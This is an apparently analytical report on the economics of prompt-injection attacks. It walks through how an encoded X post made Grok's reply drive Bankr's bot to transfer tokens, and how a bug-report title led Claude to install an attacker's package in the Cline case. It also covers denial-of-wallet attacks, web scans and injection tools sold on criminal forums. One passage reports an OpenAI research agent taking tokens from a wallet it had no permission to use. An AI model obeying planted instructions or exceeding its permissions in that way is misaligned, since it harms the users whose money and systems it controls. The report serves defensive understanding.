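In the best-documented theft by language attack, a thief took cryptocurrency worth about $150,000–200,000 in May 2026 and gave most of it back. By comparison, a software flaw cost the owners of one brand of bitcoin wallet $116 million in the same year. Most known language attacks hit cryptocurrency or open-source software, where outsiders can see what happened, so ordinary companies may have suffered larger losses that never became public.

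### The theft from Grok's wallet

Bankr is a service that lets people trade and send cryptocurrency by writing ordinary sentences on the social network X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account that xAI's chatbot, Grok, uses to answer people. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that nobody at xAI administered this wallet. According to Bankr, whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, and Bankr holds no keys. But Grok writes replies at the request of strangers, so a stranger who could control what a reply said could spend the money in the wallet.

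The wallet's transfers were limited until it held a Bankr Club membership, which is a digital token. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker sent the membership as a gift, but CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that it was already in the wallet when the attacker found it. If BeInCrypto is right, an outsider could raise the wallet's spending authority without anyone's approval.

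On 4 May 2026 the attacker posted an encoded message on X for Grok to decode. Grok's public reply contained the decoded text, an instruction for Bankr's bot to send 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker. The bot treated the reply as a command from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens.

The attacker didn't steal any keys or exploit a flaw in the blockchain's software. An earlier version of Bankr's bot had ignored replies from Grok to prevent this kind of attack, but the developers made the mistake of leaving that block out when they rewrote the bot. The bot didn't malfunction, because its new code allowed it to obey Grok. Bankr has since added a stricter block.

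Reports differ on the value of the stolen tokens. BeInCrypto gives both $150,000 and $174,000, CryptoSlate gives $155,000–200,000, and CryptoNewsLive's blog post *How a Free NFT Drained $174K From Grok's Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives $184,530. With 3 billion tokens, a difference of a thousandth of a cent in the price of each changes the total by $30,000. The price also fell by 15–20% in the hours after the theft, according to CryptoNewsLive.

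Bankr's founder said that about 80% of the funds had been returned. If the stolen tokens were worth $174,000, that would leave a loss of about $35,000. But the thief had already sold the tokens, and it is unclear from the reports whether the 80% is a share of their original value or of what he sold them for. If he sold them for $150,000 and returned 80% of that, the loss would be $54,000.

The remaining 20% is in dispute. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker kept it as an informal bug bounty, while Bankr's founder said he would discuss it with the DRB community. The DRB Task Force, a group from that community, calls the whole incident theft and says the attacker offered to return the 80% only after members had obtained his personal details.

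### Why the theft was worth attempting

CryptoNewsLive puts the transaction fee at less than a dollar. Nobody has published what the attacker spent on developing the message, but even a high estimate would have been small compared with the prize. Suppose it cost $1,300, the rough price of a successful prompt injection against the specially trained model in the SecPO tests. With one target worth $174,000, and ignoring punishment, the attempt would pay on average if its chance of success exceeded

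$1,300 ÷ $174,000 ≈ 0.75%

An attacker who expected to keep only $35,000 would need a chance of about 3.7%.

In the earlier bank example, a low fixed cost made it worthwhile to attack people with little money. Grok's wallet was also cheap to attack, but one command could move tokens worth as much as a house. If a limit enforced outside the model had let the wallet send only $1,000 before someone noticed, an attacker who spent $1,300 would have lost money even if the attack was certain to succeed.

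The attacker also had little of the usual trouble turning access into money. He moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them quickly. In the bunq test, a thief would still have needed the customer to respond to a fraudulent message. A bank can sometimes stop or reverse a payment, but recovering a completed cryptocurrency transfer depends on the recipient's cooperation, public pressure or the police.

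The thief deleted his X account within minutes, but people could still identify him. If the Task Force's account is right, being exposed cost him about $139,000 of the $174,000. The disputed remainder, about $35,000, is roughly equal to Anthropic's highest reward for a universal jailbreak. This one case is poor evidence that identification would deter others, because a more careful thief might have kept everything.

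### Three other cases with real victims

Language played a different part in each of these incidents, and its role in the first is uncertain.

| Case | Way in | What text did | What code did | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 wallets of Bankr users, May 2026 | Disputed | May have led Bankr's bot to approve transfers | Unclear; the attacker may also have obtained the wallets' keys | About $150,000, which Bankr promised to repay |
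| Cline, a coding assistant, January–February 2026 | The title of a public bug report | Got an AI reviewer to install the attacker's package | Stole a publishing credential, later used for a tampered release | About 4,000 downloads; no reported theft of money |
| Nx, a set of programming tools, August 2025 | A software flaw in the project's automated checks | Told AI tools on victims' computers to search for valuable files | Stole a publishing credential, then collected and uploaded victims' secrets | More than 2,000 exposed credentials |

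The theft from the 14 wallets came about two weeks after the Grok theft. Yellow's *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack* (2026) puts the total at roughly $150,000, or about $10,700 per wallet. The security company SlowMist found about $440,000 in three addresses linked to the attacker, but some of that money may have come from elsewhere.

SlowMist's founder blamed interactions between Grok and Bankr's bot. But Bankr warned victims that the attacker might have their seed phrases, the secret words that let anyone recreate a wallet, and told them to scan their computers for malware. Persuading a bot to make a transfer wouldn't normally reveal a seed phrase. Bankr may only have been cautious, but the attack could also have involved stolen keys, which would mean it wasn't purely a language attack.

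The history of the Cline case is much clearer. Bargury (2026) reconstructed it with an AI tool in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. Cline used Anthropic's Claude to sort incoming bug reports. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that text in a bug report's title could make the model run commands, and he told Cline on 1 January 2026. He received no answer to that message or to three more.

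Khan had tested the attack on a public copy of the project. On 28 January somebody used the same technique on the real project. Claude followed the planted instructions and installed a package that ran the attacker's code. That code tampered with files that Cline's nightly build reused, and the build then leaked the credentials for publishing new versions.

Khan published his findings on 9 February, and Cline fixed the weakness about 30 minutes later. But the attacker had already stolen a credential that still worked, and used it to publish a tampered version of Cline's command-line program on 17 February. The advisory reproduced in OSV (2026), a database of open-source flaws, confirms that the tampered version was published with a compromised credential and that Cline's extensions for code editors were unaffected.

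The tampered version was available for eight hours. Without the user's permission, it installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent with extensive access to the user's computer. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes a figure of about 4,000 downloads. Probably fewer people were affected than the title implies, because automated systems also download packages and some users download the same one repeatedly. If each download had led to half an hour of checking at $100 an hour, the clean-up would have cost $200,000.

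Nobody seems to have tried to profit. Bargury concludes that the attacker was probably a bug hunter, partly because they had just used the same account to test a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for such tests. That test used a code exploit, which turned the name of a branch (a separate line of work on a program) into a command, while the attack on Cline used language. But Cline hadn't authorised the test, and its users received software they hadn't asked for, so the case belongs with the real incidents.

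The Nx attackers also got in through a title, that of a proposed code change, but this was a code exploit because an ordinary program ran part of the title as a command. The attackers used language later, when their malicious packages prompted any AI coding tools on a victim's computer to look for sensitive files. The packages also collected credentials directly, so it's hard to say how much the AI tools added to the loss.

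Demonstrations by researchers are far more common in the news than cases like these. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four teams that broke AI agents in different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude for Chrome and an agent's stored memory. As with the bunq test, the damage these demonstrations might have caused doesn't belong in a total of actual losses.

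### Attacks that run up the bill

An attacker can also cost a victim money without stealing anything. Most companies pay for AI models by the token, both for what the model reads and for what it writes. An agent may read and write many times before it answers, and each round adds to the bill. Security researchers call an attack that deliberately increases this bill a denial-of-wallet attack.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, studied agents that use outside tools, such as a weather service. Their malicious tool returned instructions to complete several lengthy steps before the agent could get the result. In most tests the agent complied and then gave the user a correct answer. Apart from the delay and the bill, the user had little reason to suspect an attack.

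The attack increased costs up to 658-fold. That largest increase was for Mistral Large on one set of tasks, where average output rose from 87 tokens per request to 57,255. The smallest increase among the six models and two sets of tasks was about 66-fold. At a hypothetical $10 per million output tokens, the 658-fold increase would raise the cost of a request from less than a tenth of a cent to 57 cents.

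The multiple is so large partly because the normal output was so short. It also excludes the price of input, and Zhou and colleagues ran the tests in a simulator. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried a similar attack on a working installation of OpenClaw and estimated the total cost. The table shows the most expensive setting they tried on each model.

| Model | Normal request | Request under attack | Increase |
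|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.023 | 2.9 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.286 | 14.8 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $1.011 | 5.4 times |

Gemini read more than 13,000 tokens even for a normal request, because OpenClaw sends its standing instructions and tool descriptions every time. The baseline was therefore much higher than if only output were counted. The models also reduced their own work by writing short scripts for repetitive tasks. Under attack, Gemini's output rose only from 267 to 1,273 tokens, while its input rose from about 13,000 to 219,000.

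Input grows this quickly because the agent rereads the conversation in each round. If a tool returns 10,000 tokens and the agent makes 20 more calls to the model, the company pays to process those tokens 20 more times. At $3 per million tokens, that adds 60 cents. Model makers charge less for repeated input that they have temporarily stored. Dong and Lu left out this discount, so their dollar figures are upper limits.

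At 82 cents per request, the largest increase in the table, an attacker would have to affect about 121,000 requests to cost a victim $100,000. That could happen at a company whose agents run automatically all day, but a person who uses an assistant occasionally would lose very little. The most expensive version of the attack on Claude also ended without giving the user the expected result.

Companies that run models on their own hardware instead lose computing capacity and pay for more electricity. Zhou and colleagues found that the attack roughly halved the speed of other work on the same machines. In one set of tests, energy use rose from about 6 watt-hours to 3,159. At a hypothetical 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that much electricity costs only 47 cents, so the lost capacity would usually matter more.

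Thieves have little reason to use these attacks, because the victim's extra spending goes to the model maker or the electricity company. In the profit condition, V is zero unless someone pays the attacker, such as a competitor or a victim of extortion. An attacker who wants to harm a company rather than rob it doesn't need V to be positive.

A spending limit is more useful than a filter against these attacks. Standard monitors flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks in Zhou and colleagues' tests, since the text contained nothing obviously harmful. Limits on tokens and tool calls didn't stop the attack either, but they capped the damage. With a limit of 50 cents per request, a company with 10,000 affected requests a day could lose at most $5,000 daily.

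*Persistent Billable State* (2026) reports that a scan of publicly available code found few such limits. Its authors reported the problem to the maintainers of a widely used kit for connecting agents to tools, who closed the report and said that the application using the kit should control what the model rereads. None of these three studies involved a real victim.

### What the record misses

Two public databases list the Grok theft, but neither entry is based on an independent investigation. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* relies on two online articles, whose headlines put the loss at $200,000 and $150,000. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* comes from a system that collects news automatically. Its AI-generated summary doesn't mention the returned money, so a reader could think the victim lost about five times the actual amount. Anyone who combined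 the two databases without checking for duplicates would also count the theft twice.

These databases include an incident only if somebody publishes it and an editor or program notices it. The Cline attack happened months before the Grok theft but has a later number in the AI Incident Database, which suggests that it was added late. A count by date of entry could therefore rise because reporting has improved, even if attacks have not become more common.

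Blockchains also distort the record because their transfers are public. Anyone could look up the transfer from Grok's wallet and see how many tokens had moved. If planted text made a company's email assistant send a confidential contract to a competitor, no public ledger would record it. Many laws require companies to disclose the loss of personal data, but a leaked contract may not be covered, and the company would have a reason to keep quiet.

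The company may not know what happened either. Its logs might record that an agent sent a file, when, and under which account, but not the text that led it to do so. Even with the full text, an investigator may struggle to tell which of several documents influenced the model, or whether the agent made a mistake. The Grok attacker deleted his message, so CryptoSlate relied on other people's descriptions of it. Bargury recovered the bug report used against Cline from a public archive, but not the attacker's scripts. Without that archive, an investigator might have recorded the case as ordinary credential theft.

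Misclassified incidents can also inflate the record. Press coverage often calls the theft from the 14 Bankr wallets a prompt injection, although the warning about seed phrases leaves the cause uncertain. Severity ratings are also inconsistent. Cline rated its tampered release low severity, but Bargury considered it as serious as such incidents get.

### How the known losses compare with others

The two Bankr thefts took tokens worth about $324,000 in total, using the $174,000 estimate for the first. That is small for cryptocurrency crime. Halborn (2026) lists thefts of $1.88 million, $2.8 million and $10.7 million in the same month, through weaknesses in three cryptocurrency systems. The list covers the month's largest hacks, so these thefts are not typical, but the smallest is still more than ten times the Grok theft.

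The largest losses are far higher than these. Fortune (2026) describes the theft of $116 million from owners of Coldcard devices, which store the keys to a person's bitcoin. A flaw made the devices' recovery phrases predictable, so attackers could guess them without touching the device. Fortune counts 207 cryptocurrency hacks over six months. According to Yellow, losses in April 2026 alone exceeded $630 million, including $285 million from the trading platform Drift after months of social engineering. Attackers have thus made far more money so far by persuading people than by persuading AI systems.

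Underreporting could explain some of this gap. If only 1% of the money lost to language attacks was publicly reported, the $324,000 would imply a true total of about $32 million, still only about 5% of April's cryptocurrency losses. But the 1% figure is a guess, and a single hidden theft of $100 million would greatly change the comparison.

Ordinary data breaches are also much more expensive. The average breach in IBM's 2025 survey cost $4.44 million, more than 13 times the combined loss from the two Bankr thefts. That average includes the costs of investigation, lost business and notifying customers, which the figures for stolen tokens leave out. Ransomware victims paid about $814 million in 2024, excluding the cost of interrupted work, according to the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis.

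These comparisons measure past losses, not how dangerous each attack is. Criminals have had decades to build businesses around stolen passwords and ransomware, while few AI agents could move money until recently. A low total for language attacks could mean that they seldom succeed, that few targets are worth attacking, or that victims haven't noticed.

Agents can do as much damage without an attacker. An earlier cryptocurrency bot sent about $250,000 of tokens to a stranger because of a coding error, according to John in *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet*. That is more than any estimate of the Grok theft. In June 2026, an OpenAI research model took tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use, so that it could pay fees on a cryptocurrency test network. Nobody had tricked it into taking them, though they had little real value, according to Grigera Naón (2026)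 in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused harm with no attacker involved. Cyera sells tools for protecting company data, so it benefits from a long list. The headline count also doesn't show how serious the cases were, so comparing 188 accidents with a handful of attacks doesn't establish that accidents cost more. For a company deciding how much authority to give an agent, the cause may not matter much. A limit on what the agent can spend would have reduced the losses from both the coding error and the theft.

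## Who attacks when attacks are cheap, and why are there not more of them?

Cheap attacks attract less skilled attackers and make poorer victims worth robbing. Yet most of the planted text that researchers have found on public websites comes from pranksters, marketers and the websites' own operators, and only a few thefts by language attack are known. Thieves also have expenses besides hijacking the AI system, and at least one of these is often larger.

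### What a lower fixed cost changes

Rearranging the profit condition gives the smallest amount that an attacker must take from each victim to break even:

V = [c + (F + S) / n] ÷ p

Suppose an attacker can reach 1,000 targets at two cents each, succeeds against 1% of them, and faces no expected punishment (S = 0). If the fixed cost is $200,000, each success must bring in $20,002 for the attacker to break even. If the fixed cost is $300, the attacker needs only $32 per success, an amount that far more people have to steal.

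The fixed cost also depends on the attacker's skills. Someone who can't program would have to learn for years before writing a code exploit, or pay somebody else for one, but may already be good at writing persuasive messages. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), a benchmark of attempts to manipulate customer-service agents for profit, uses direct prompt injection, which requires only the company's chat window, so someone with no technical training could try it.

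Attackers also have less reason to choose their victims carefully. Someone who has paid only $300 for a text may find that checking who is rich costs more than attacking everybody, so volume replaces selection. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, worked out when attacking everybody pays:

d > C ÷ (G + C)

Here d is the share of targets who would yield a profit, G is the net gain from one of them, and C is the cost of attacking one target. If 1% of targets would yield a profit, the net gain from each must be more than 99 times the cost of an attack. With the figures from the earlier bank example, the formula gives the same break-even rate, 0.04%.

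Beyond a certain point, a lower fixed cost makes little difference. With 1,000 targets and a 1% success rate, even an attack that cost nothing to develop would have to take $2 from each victim to break even, because the attacker pays for 100 deliveries per success. A $300 development cost raises that minimum to $32, and an expected punishment of $5,000 would raise it to $532. The attacker would then have much more reason to worry about arrest than about the development cost.

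### Finding victims worth attacking

Most internet users neglect some security advice, and most of them come to no harm in a given year. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) tries to explain why. If a single weak defence were enough to attract an attacker, far more people would lose money. They argue that someone who attacks people in bulk faces everyone's combined defences, because the attack has to pay on average. An attacker who knows the name of a customer's dog may occasionally get into that customer's bank account, but finding out the dogs' names for a million people would cost far more than the information is worth.

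Herley's work on Nigerian scams shows how an attack that costs almost nothing to send can still lose money if too many of the people who reply never pay. Every reply to a scam email leads to a long correspondence. Suppose a believable email brings 1,000 replies, each reply takes $30 of the scammer's time, and ten people eventually pay $2,000 each. The scammer spends $30,000 and collects $20,000. Sceptical people don't reply to an absurd email about West African riches, so it might bring only 100 replies, but eight of those people pay. The scammer then spends $3,000 and collects $16,000.

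Attackers who can't get their victims to select themselves need another way to recognise them. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), Herley gives an example in which one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among everyone else. By comparison, a mammogram is positive only about 14.5 times as often in women with breast cancer as in women without it.

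Language attacks could make this sorting easier. In the promptware attacks that Brodt and colleagues describe, the attacker can use the hijacked model to list the data and tools it can reach, instead of searching each mailbox by hand. If an agent can make payments, the attacker might also be able to steal money without corresponding with its owner. Both changes would reduce the work that made the scams Herley describes hard to expand, and this may eventually matter more than the low cost of writing the text.

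Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) argues that an attacker who selects a few specific victims needs value to be both visible and concentrated in a small number of hands. Cryptocurrency wallets meet this condition unusually well because anyone can look up their balances. A company's AI assistant usually doesn't, because an outsider can't easily tell whether it has access to anything valuable, such as the payroll.

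### Turning access into money

A thief with somebody's bank password still has to move the money out of reach. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit money mules, people who receive the stolen money and send it on by a method that can't be reversed. Herley says a mule is useful only once or twice before the transfers start to fail. The need to recruit mules therefore limits how much thieves can steal, which may explain why stolen credentials have sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

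Suppose a gang has the passwords to 1,000 accounts but only 20 money mules, each of whom can pass on two transfers. The gang can rob only 40 accounts, and a language attack that supplied another 10,000 passwords for free would not raise that number.

Attackers face a similar difficulty with AI agents that trade shares. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) reports an experiment in which a single false news item led an agent with $20,000 of buying power to take a position worth $16,000–17,000. Writing the item with a language model cost less than a cent, and reaching more agents that read the same news cost nothing. But the estimated profit from trading ahead of the agents' orders was only $10 per agent. To make $10,000, an attacker would need 1,000 agents, as well as capital and access to a broker, who would normally know the attacker's name.

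These limits can change quickly. Herley described ransomware as one possible way to make money from an infected computer, and one that worked best against people with poor backups. It has since become a major criminal business. Cryptocurrency let gangs collect ransoms without money mules, and the same access to a computer became much more valuable. Florêncio and Herley's argument explains why cheap attacks may fail to pay, but it does not show that they will stay unprofitable.

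Bulk attacks also make it harder to avoid arrest. Herley points out that an attack on millions of people alerts defenders and rival criminals, who may copy it. Even someone who attacks a single victim may leave a trail, as the Grok thief did.

Criminals who already have a working method are slow to adopt another. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams predicted that the high fixed cost of developing exploits would lead mass attackers to rely on a few simple ones and to take up new ones slowly. Data on two million attack signatures supported the prediction. Language attacks cost less to develop than most exploits, so attackers should take them up faster. But a phishing gang would still have to learn which AI systems its victims use, what those systems can do and how to profit from them.

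### What researchers have found on the web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for indirect prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2–3 billion web pages. The researchers first searched for phrases common in known injections. Most of the matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection, so they used Google's Gemini model to separate passages that fit the page's subject from those that looked out of place. People then checked the results.

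Much of what remained was harmless. Some website owners had planted text to make AI assistants talk in a silly way, and others wanted assistants to add useful context to their summaries. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over their competitors, in at least one case with text that seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. One site tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finished loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files, but most looked like individual experiments or pranks. Hardly any used the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

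Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It didn't publish the number of cases, so the increase is hard to interpret. A rise from 25 cases to 33 would be 32%, but two counts that small typically differ by about √(25 + 33), or roughly eight, by chance alone. A rise from 2,500 to 3,300 would be far too large for chance, unless a few websites had copied the same text onto many pages.

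Common Crawl skips pages that require a login or forbid automated copying, which excludes most social media. It also contains no private email, calendar invitations or company documents. Even on public pages, a search for familiar phrases will miss text that looks ordinary, such as the message that got past bunq's filters because it resembled transaction data.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the totals that Google left out. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases. After checking the 27,860 matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts (roughly, websites) out of 24.8 million, or one in 87,000.

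The websites' own operators had planted 80.6% of these injections. Another 17.6% were in material that outsiders had supplied, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and other user posts. Comments are an obvious place to attack readers of somebody else's website, so the 1.8% figure suggests that few people were trying, or at least that few were using familiar phrases.

Most of the planted text also didn't work. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials on 13 models and found that compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its original structure, the rate was 0.2–1.1%. These trials tested existing injections, most of which apparently took little effort to write. A determined attacker would probably do better.

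Two security companies have published smaller collections. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described 12 cases in March 2026. It also classified the wider set of cases it had detected according to the attacker's apparent aim. The largest group, 28.6%, only tried to make an AI system produce irrelevant output. Another 14.2% tried to destroy data, and 6.2% tried to trigger unauthorised payments. Unit 42 rated severity by aim, not by chance of success, so a crude instruction to delete a database counts as critical even if no model would obey it.

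In April 2026, Sewani reported ten cases for the security company Forcepoint in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. One is a website that tells AI agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Unit 42 lists the same site, so adding the two collections would count it twice. The site may be an experiment, since a thief who posts a PayPal link on a public page is much easier to investigate, though Sewani calls it a weapon ready for immediate use. Another of the ten mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden text that players try to find in hacking contests.

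Sewani also argues that similar text on several websites points to organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues did find that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections in their full collection. But people also copy jokes and tricks from social media and blog posts, which would produce the same pattern. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

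The most convincing criminal case in these collections is an ad for military-style glasses, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. The page offered a fake discount, displayed invented customer comments, and contained 24 attempts to get an AI ad checker to approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real checker. Still, the attempt made financial sense because the scammers already had a way to collect money from people and only needed to get their ad past the checker.

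### Injection tools for sale

In August 2026 the technology press reported that criminals were building tools for indirect prompt injection (for instance, Underhill, 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*). The reports are based on *Notes from Underground*, in which the email-security company Proofpoint describes advertisements it found on closed criminal forums. The tools generated emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with planted text that a human reader would not notice, and subscriptions started at about $150 a month. Calendar invitations are a particular concern because some programs add them to the victim's calendar automatically, and an AI assistant may then read them.

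A subscription lets many criminals share one developer's fixed cost. If the tool works as well as the bank example assumes, the margin is three cents per target, and a subscriber would need to reach 5,000 targets a month to recover $150. That is a small number for bulk email.

Proofpoint doubted that an AI system would process the text in one of the PDF files as its author intended. It also had not seen criminals use these methods regularly or on a large scale. The seller collects the subscription whether or not the buyer steals anything, so the advertisements are better evidence of interest than of profitable attacks. Subscriber numbers would be more informative, but nobody seems to have published them.

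Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that advertisements to hire or work with AI specialists have increased on criminal forums since January 2026. Some are for prompt engineers, who write instructions for AI models. The increase may have little to do with attacks on AI systems, since a gang could also hire a prompt engineer to help write scam messages.

### The attackers' motives

The evidence is much better for some motives than for others.

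| Who | What they want | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pranksters | Amusement, or to annoy AI companies | Visible in every web scan |
| Marketers and job applicants | A recommendation, a good review or an interview | Visible; about 1,500 injections aimed at reputation in Khodayari and colleagues' full collection |
| Website owners | To keep AI systems away or detect them | Visible; about 4,000 injections to protect content and 3,000 to identify AI systems |
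| Bounty hunters and researchers | Rewards, reputation or a job | Visible in contests and bounty programmes; hard to tell from thieves in web scans |
| Thieves | Money, or data they can sell | A few known thefts, the glasses advertisement and the tools for sale; their number is a guess |
| States | Secrets or sabotage | None in these scans; inferred from their interest in code exploits |

The profit condition helps explain why marketers are so easy to find. Adding a hidden sentence to one's own website costs almost nothing and is unlikely to interest the police. A hotel that gets an AI assistant to recommend it also collects the money easily, because guests pay for their rooms as usual. With c, F and S all close to zero, even a tiny chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

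States already buy zero-days, and they can benefit from a stolen document without selling it, so Herley's arguments about profit don't apply to them. But a government that can afford a reliable code exploit may see no need for an attack that fails most of the time. Web scans can't show how often states have tried such attacks, because a spy would have good reason to send planted text privately to a chosen target instead of publishing it.

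Sometimes a company the user already deals with plants the text. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer who made ordinary queries with the Chinese company's official command-line tool and received error messages containing instructions for his AI agent. The instructions were to provide his login name, his internet address, the location of his code, and the instructions the agent was working under. Alibaba Cloud said this was a measure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop returning such prompts. The developer supplied nothing, and there is no evidence that anyone else's agent did.

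### Unprofitable or unseen?

The modest number of known attacks could mean that theft through language attacks doesn't pay yet, or that much of it goes unseen.

Several findings suggest that these attacks don't pay for thieves. Thieves could plant text on public websites as easily as marketers can, but researchers have found few convincing attempts. Thieves also seem to have made little use of the better techniques researchers have published, although copying them would cost almost nothing. Proofpoint's explanation is that criminals have little incentive to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. Google says that hijacked AI systems often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably in the past.

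Companies' spending on defence may be another reason there are not more attacks. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked the risks by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says that companies work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. If that is right, the low count is partly a result of the spending, and a company that spent less because of the low count could make the attacks profitable again. But the ranking reflects the opinions of people who work on the problem, and they may overestimate its importance.

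The Alibaba case shows what a web scan can miss. The company's servers sent the instructions only when a request included the exact identifying text of its command-line tool, so an ordinary web crawler would never have received them. The public learned about them because one developer examined the replies and posted his findings on a forum. A thief who emailed planted text to one company's assistant would leave even less for outsiders to find.

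Low profit better explains why there are not more bulk attacks through public web pages, because researchers have searched more than a billion web addresses and found few serious attempts. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of attacks sent privately to chosen companies, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence either way.

The spread of agents that can make payments should help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose 10,000 agents read a page with an instruction to send $5,000, 0.2% of those that can pay do so, and banks reverse half of the payments. If only 1% of the agents can pay, the thief can expect $500. If half can pay, the thief can expect $25,000. If low profit deters thieves, attempts should increase soon after agents gain the ability to pay, especially where nobody can reverse a payment. If attacks are already common but unseen, better logs and stricter reporting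 rules should uncover many past thefts, including thefts from companies whose agents have gained no new powers.

A rise in reported thefts wouldn't settle the question, because people notice missing money more readily than a copied document. Researchers would also need to count attempts. Herley suggested creating fake bank accounts to waste criminals' time, and decoys could also be used to count attempts. A security company could set up mailboxes and wallets that appear to belong to real businesses, let some of their AI assistants make payments, and count how often planted text arrives. If 300,000 incoming emails contained none, the true rate for mailboxes like these would probably be below one in 100,000. If planted text arrived regularly, even at assistants that couldn't pay, the attacks would be more common than the public record suggests.

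## How much should an organisation spend on defence, and on what?

Under the best-known model of security spending, a company with a 20% chance of losing $2 million in a year should spend at most about $147,000 a year to reduce that risk. This limit can be wrong when attackers respond to the defences. When attacks are cheap, restricting what a hijacked agent can do often saves more than trying to stop every attack, though it can also make the agent less useful.

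### The 37% limit

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. The model uses five quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Loss if an attack succeeds | $2 million |
| t | Chance that somebody attacks during the year | 40% |
| v | Chance that the attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more | 50% |
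| z | Additional spending on security | The firm chooses this |
| B(z) | Chance that the attack succeeds after that spending | Falls as z rises |

Without further spending, the expected loss is v × t × λ, which is $400,000 in the example. The firm should choose the z that gives the largest value of

net benefit = [v − B(z)] × t × λ − z

It should therefore keep spending until the next dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar.

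Gordon and Loeb assumed that every dollar helps, that each helps less than the one before, and that no finite sum makes vulnerable information perfectly safe. Many curves fit that description, and they studied two families:

B(z) = v / (αz + 1)^β and B(z) = v^(αz + 1)

Here α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys. For both families, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best level of spending, z, is less than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In the example, that limit is about $147,000.

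The best amount to spend is often well below the limit. Suppose β is 1 and α is 0.00001, so that the first $100,000 halves the chance of a successful attack. The firm does best to spend only that $100,000, which reduces its expected loss by $200,000, for a net benefit of $100,000. Spending the full $147,000 would reduce the net benefit to about $91,000.

The 37% limit applies only to spending on top of existing protection, and only if new defences have no set-up cost. A $40,000 set-up cost would raise the limit in the example by ten percentage points. Gordon and Loeb also excluded catastrophic losses, because a firm may reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid ruin.

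Under their second family of curves, a system can be so easy to attack that the firm should spend nothing on protecting it. With α at 0.00001 and t × λ at $400,000, the firm should spend nothing when v is below about 10% or above about 70%. Below the lower threshold the information is already fairly safe, and above the upper one each dollar buys too little protection. If a persistent attacker can almost always fool a company's agent, the company may do better to spend its money on limiting the damage.

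### Counterexamples

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit holds for every curve that meets their assumptions. *Investing in Cybersecurity* reports that Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended it to many more curves. The limit holds whenever no dollar removes a larger share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed curves relating spending to risk that meet all the model's original assumptions but justify spending close to 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed a technical requirement about how smoothly the curve bends, the share got arbitrarily close to 100%. For example, if $390,000 would eliminate a $400,000 expected loss, and each dollar removes an equal part of it, every dollar spent saves slightly more than a dollar. The firm should then spend the whole $390,000.

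Hausken had earlier shown that the limit can fail when the first dollars spent achieve little and later ones achieve much more. A control on outgoing messages might fit this pattern if it protects little until the company has connected it to every agent.

The counterexamples can matter less in money terms than the percentages suggest. On a curve near Willemson's 50% case, the firm in the example should spend about $200,000, for a total cost of about $300,000 a year including the remaining expected loss. If it mistakenly followed the 37% rule and stopped at $147,000, its total cost would be about $307,000, only $7,000 more.

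### Attackers who respond

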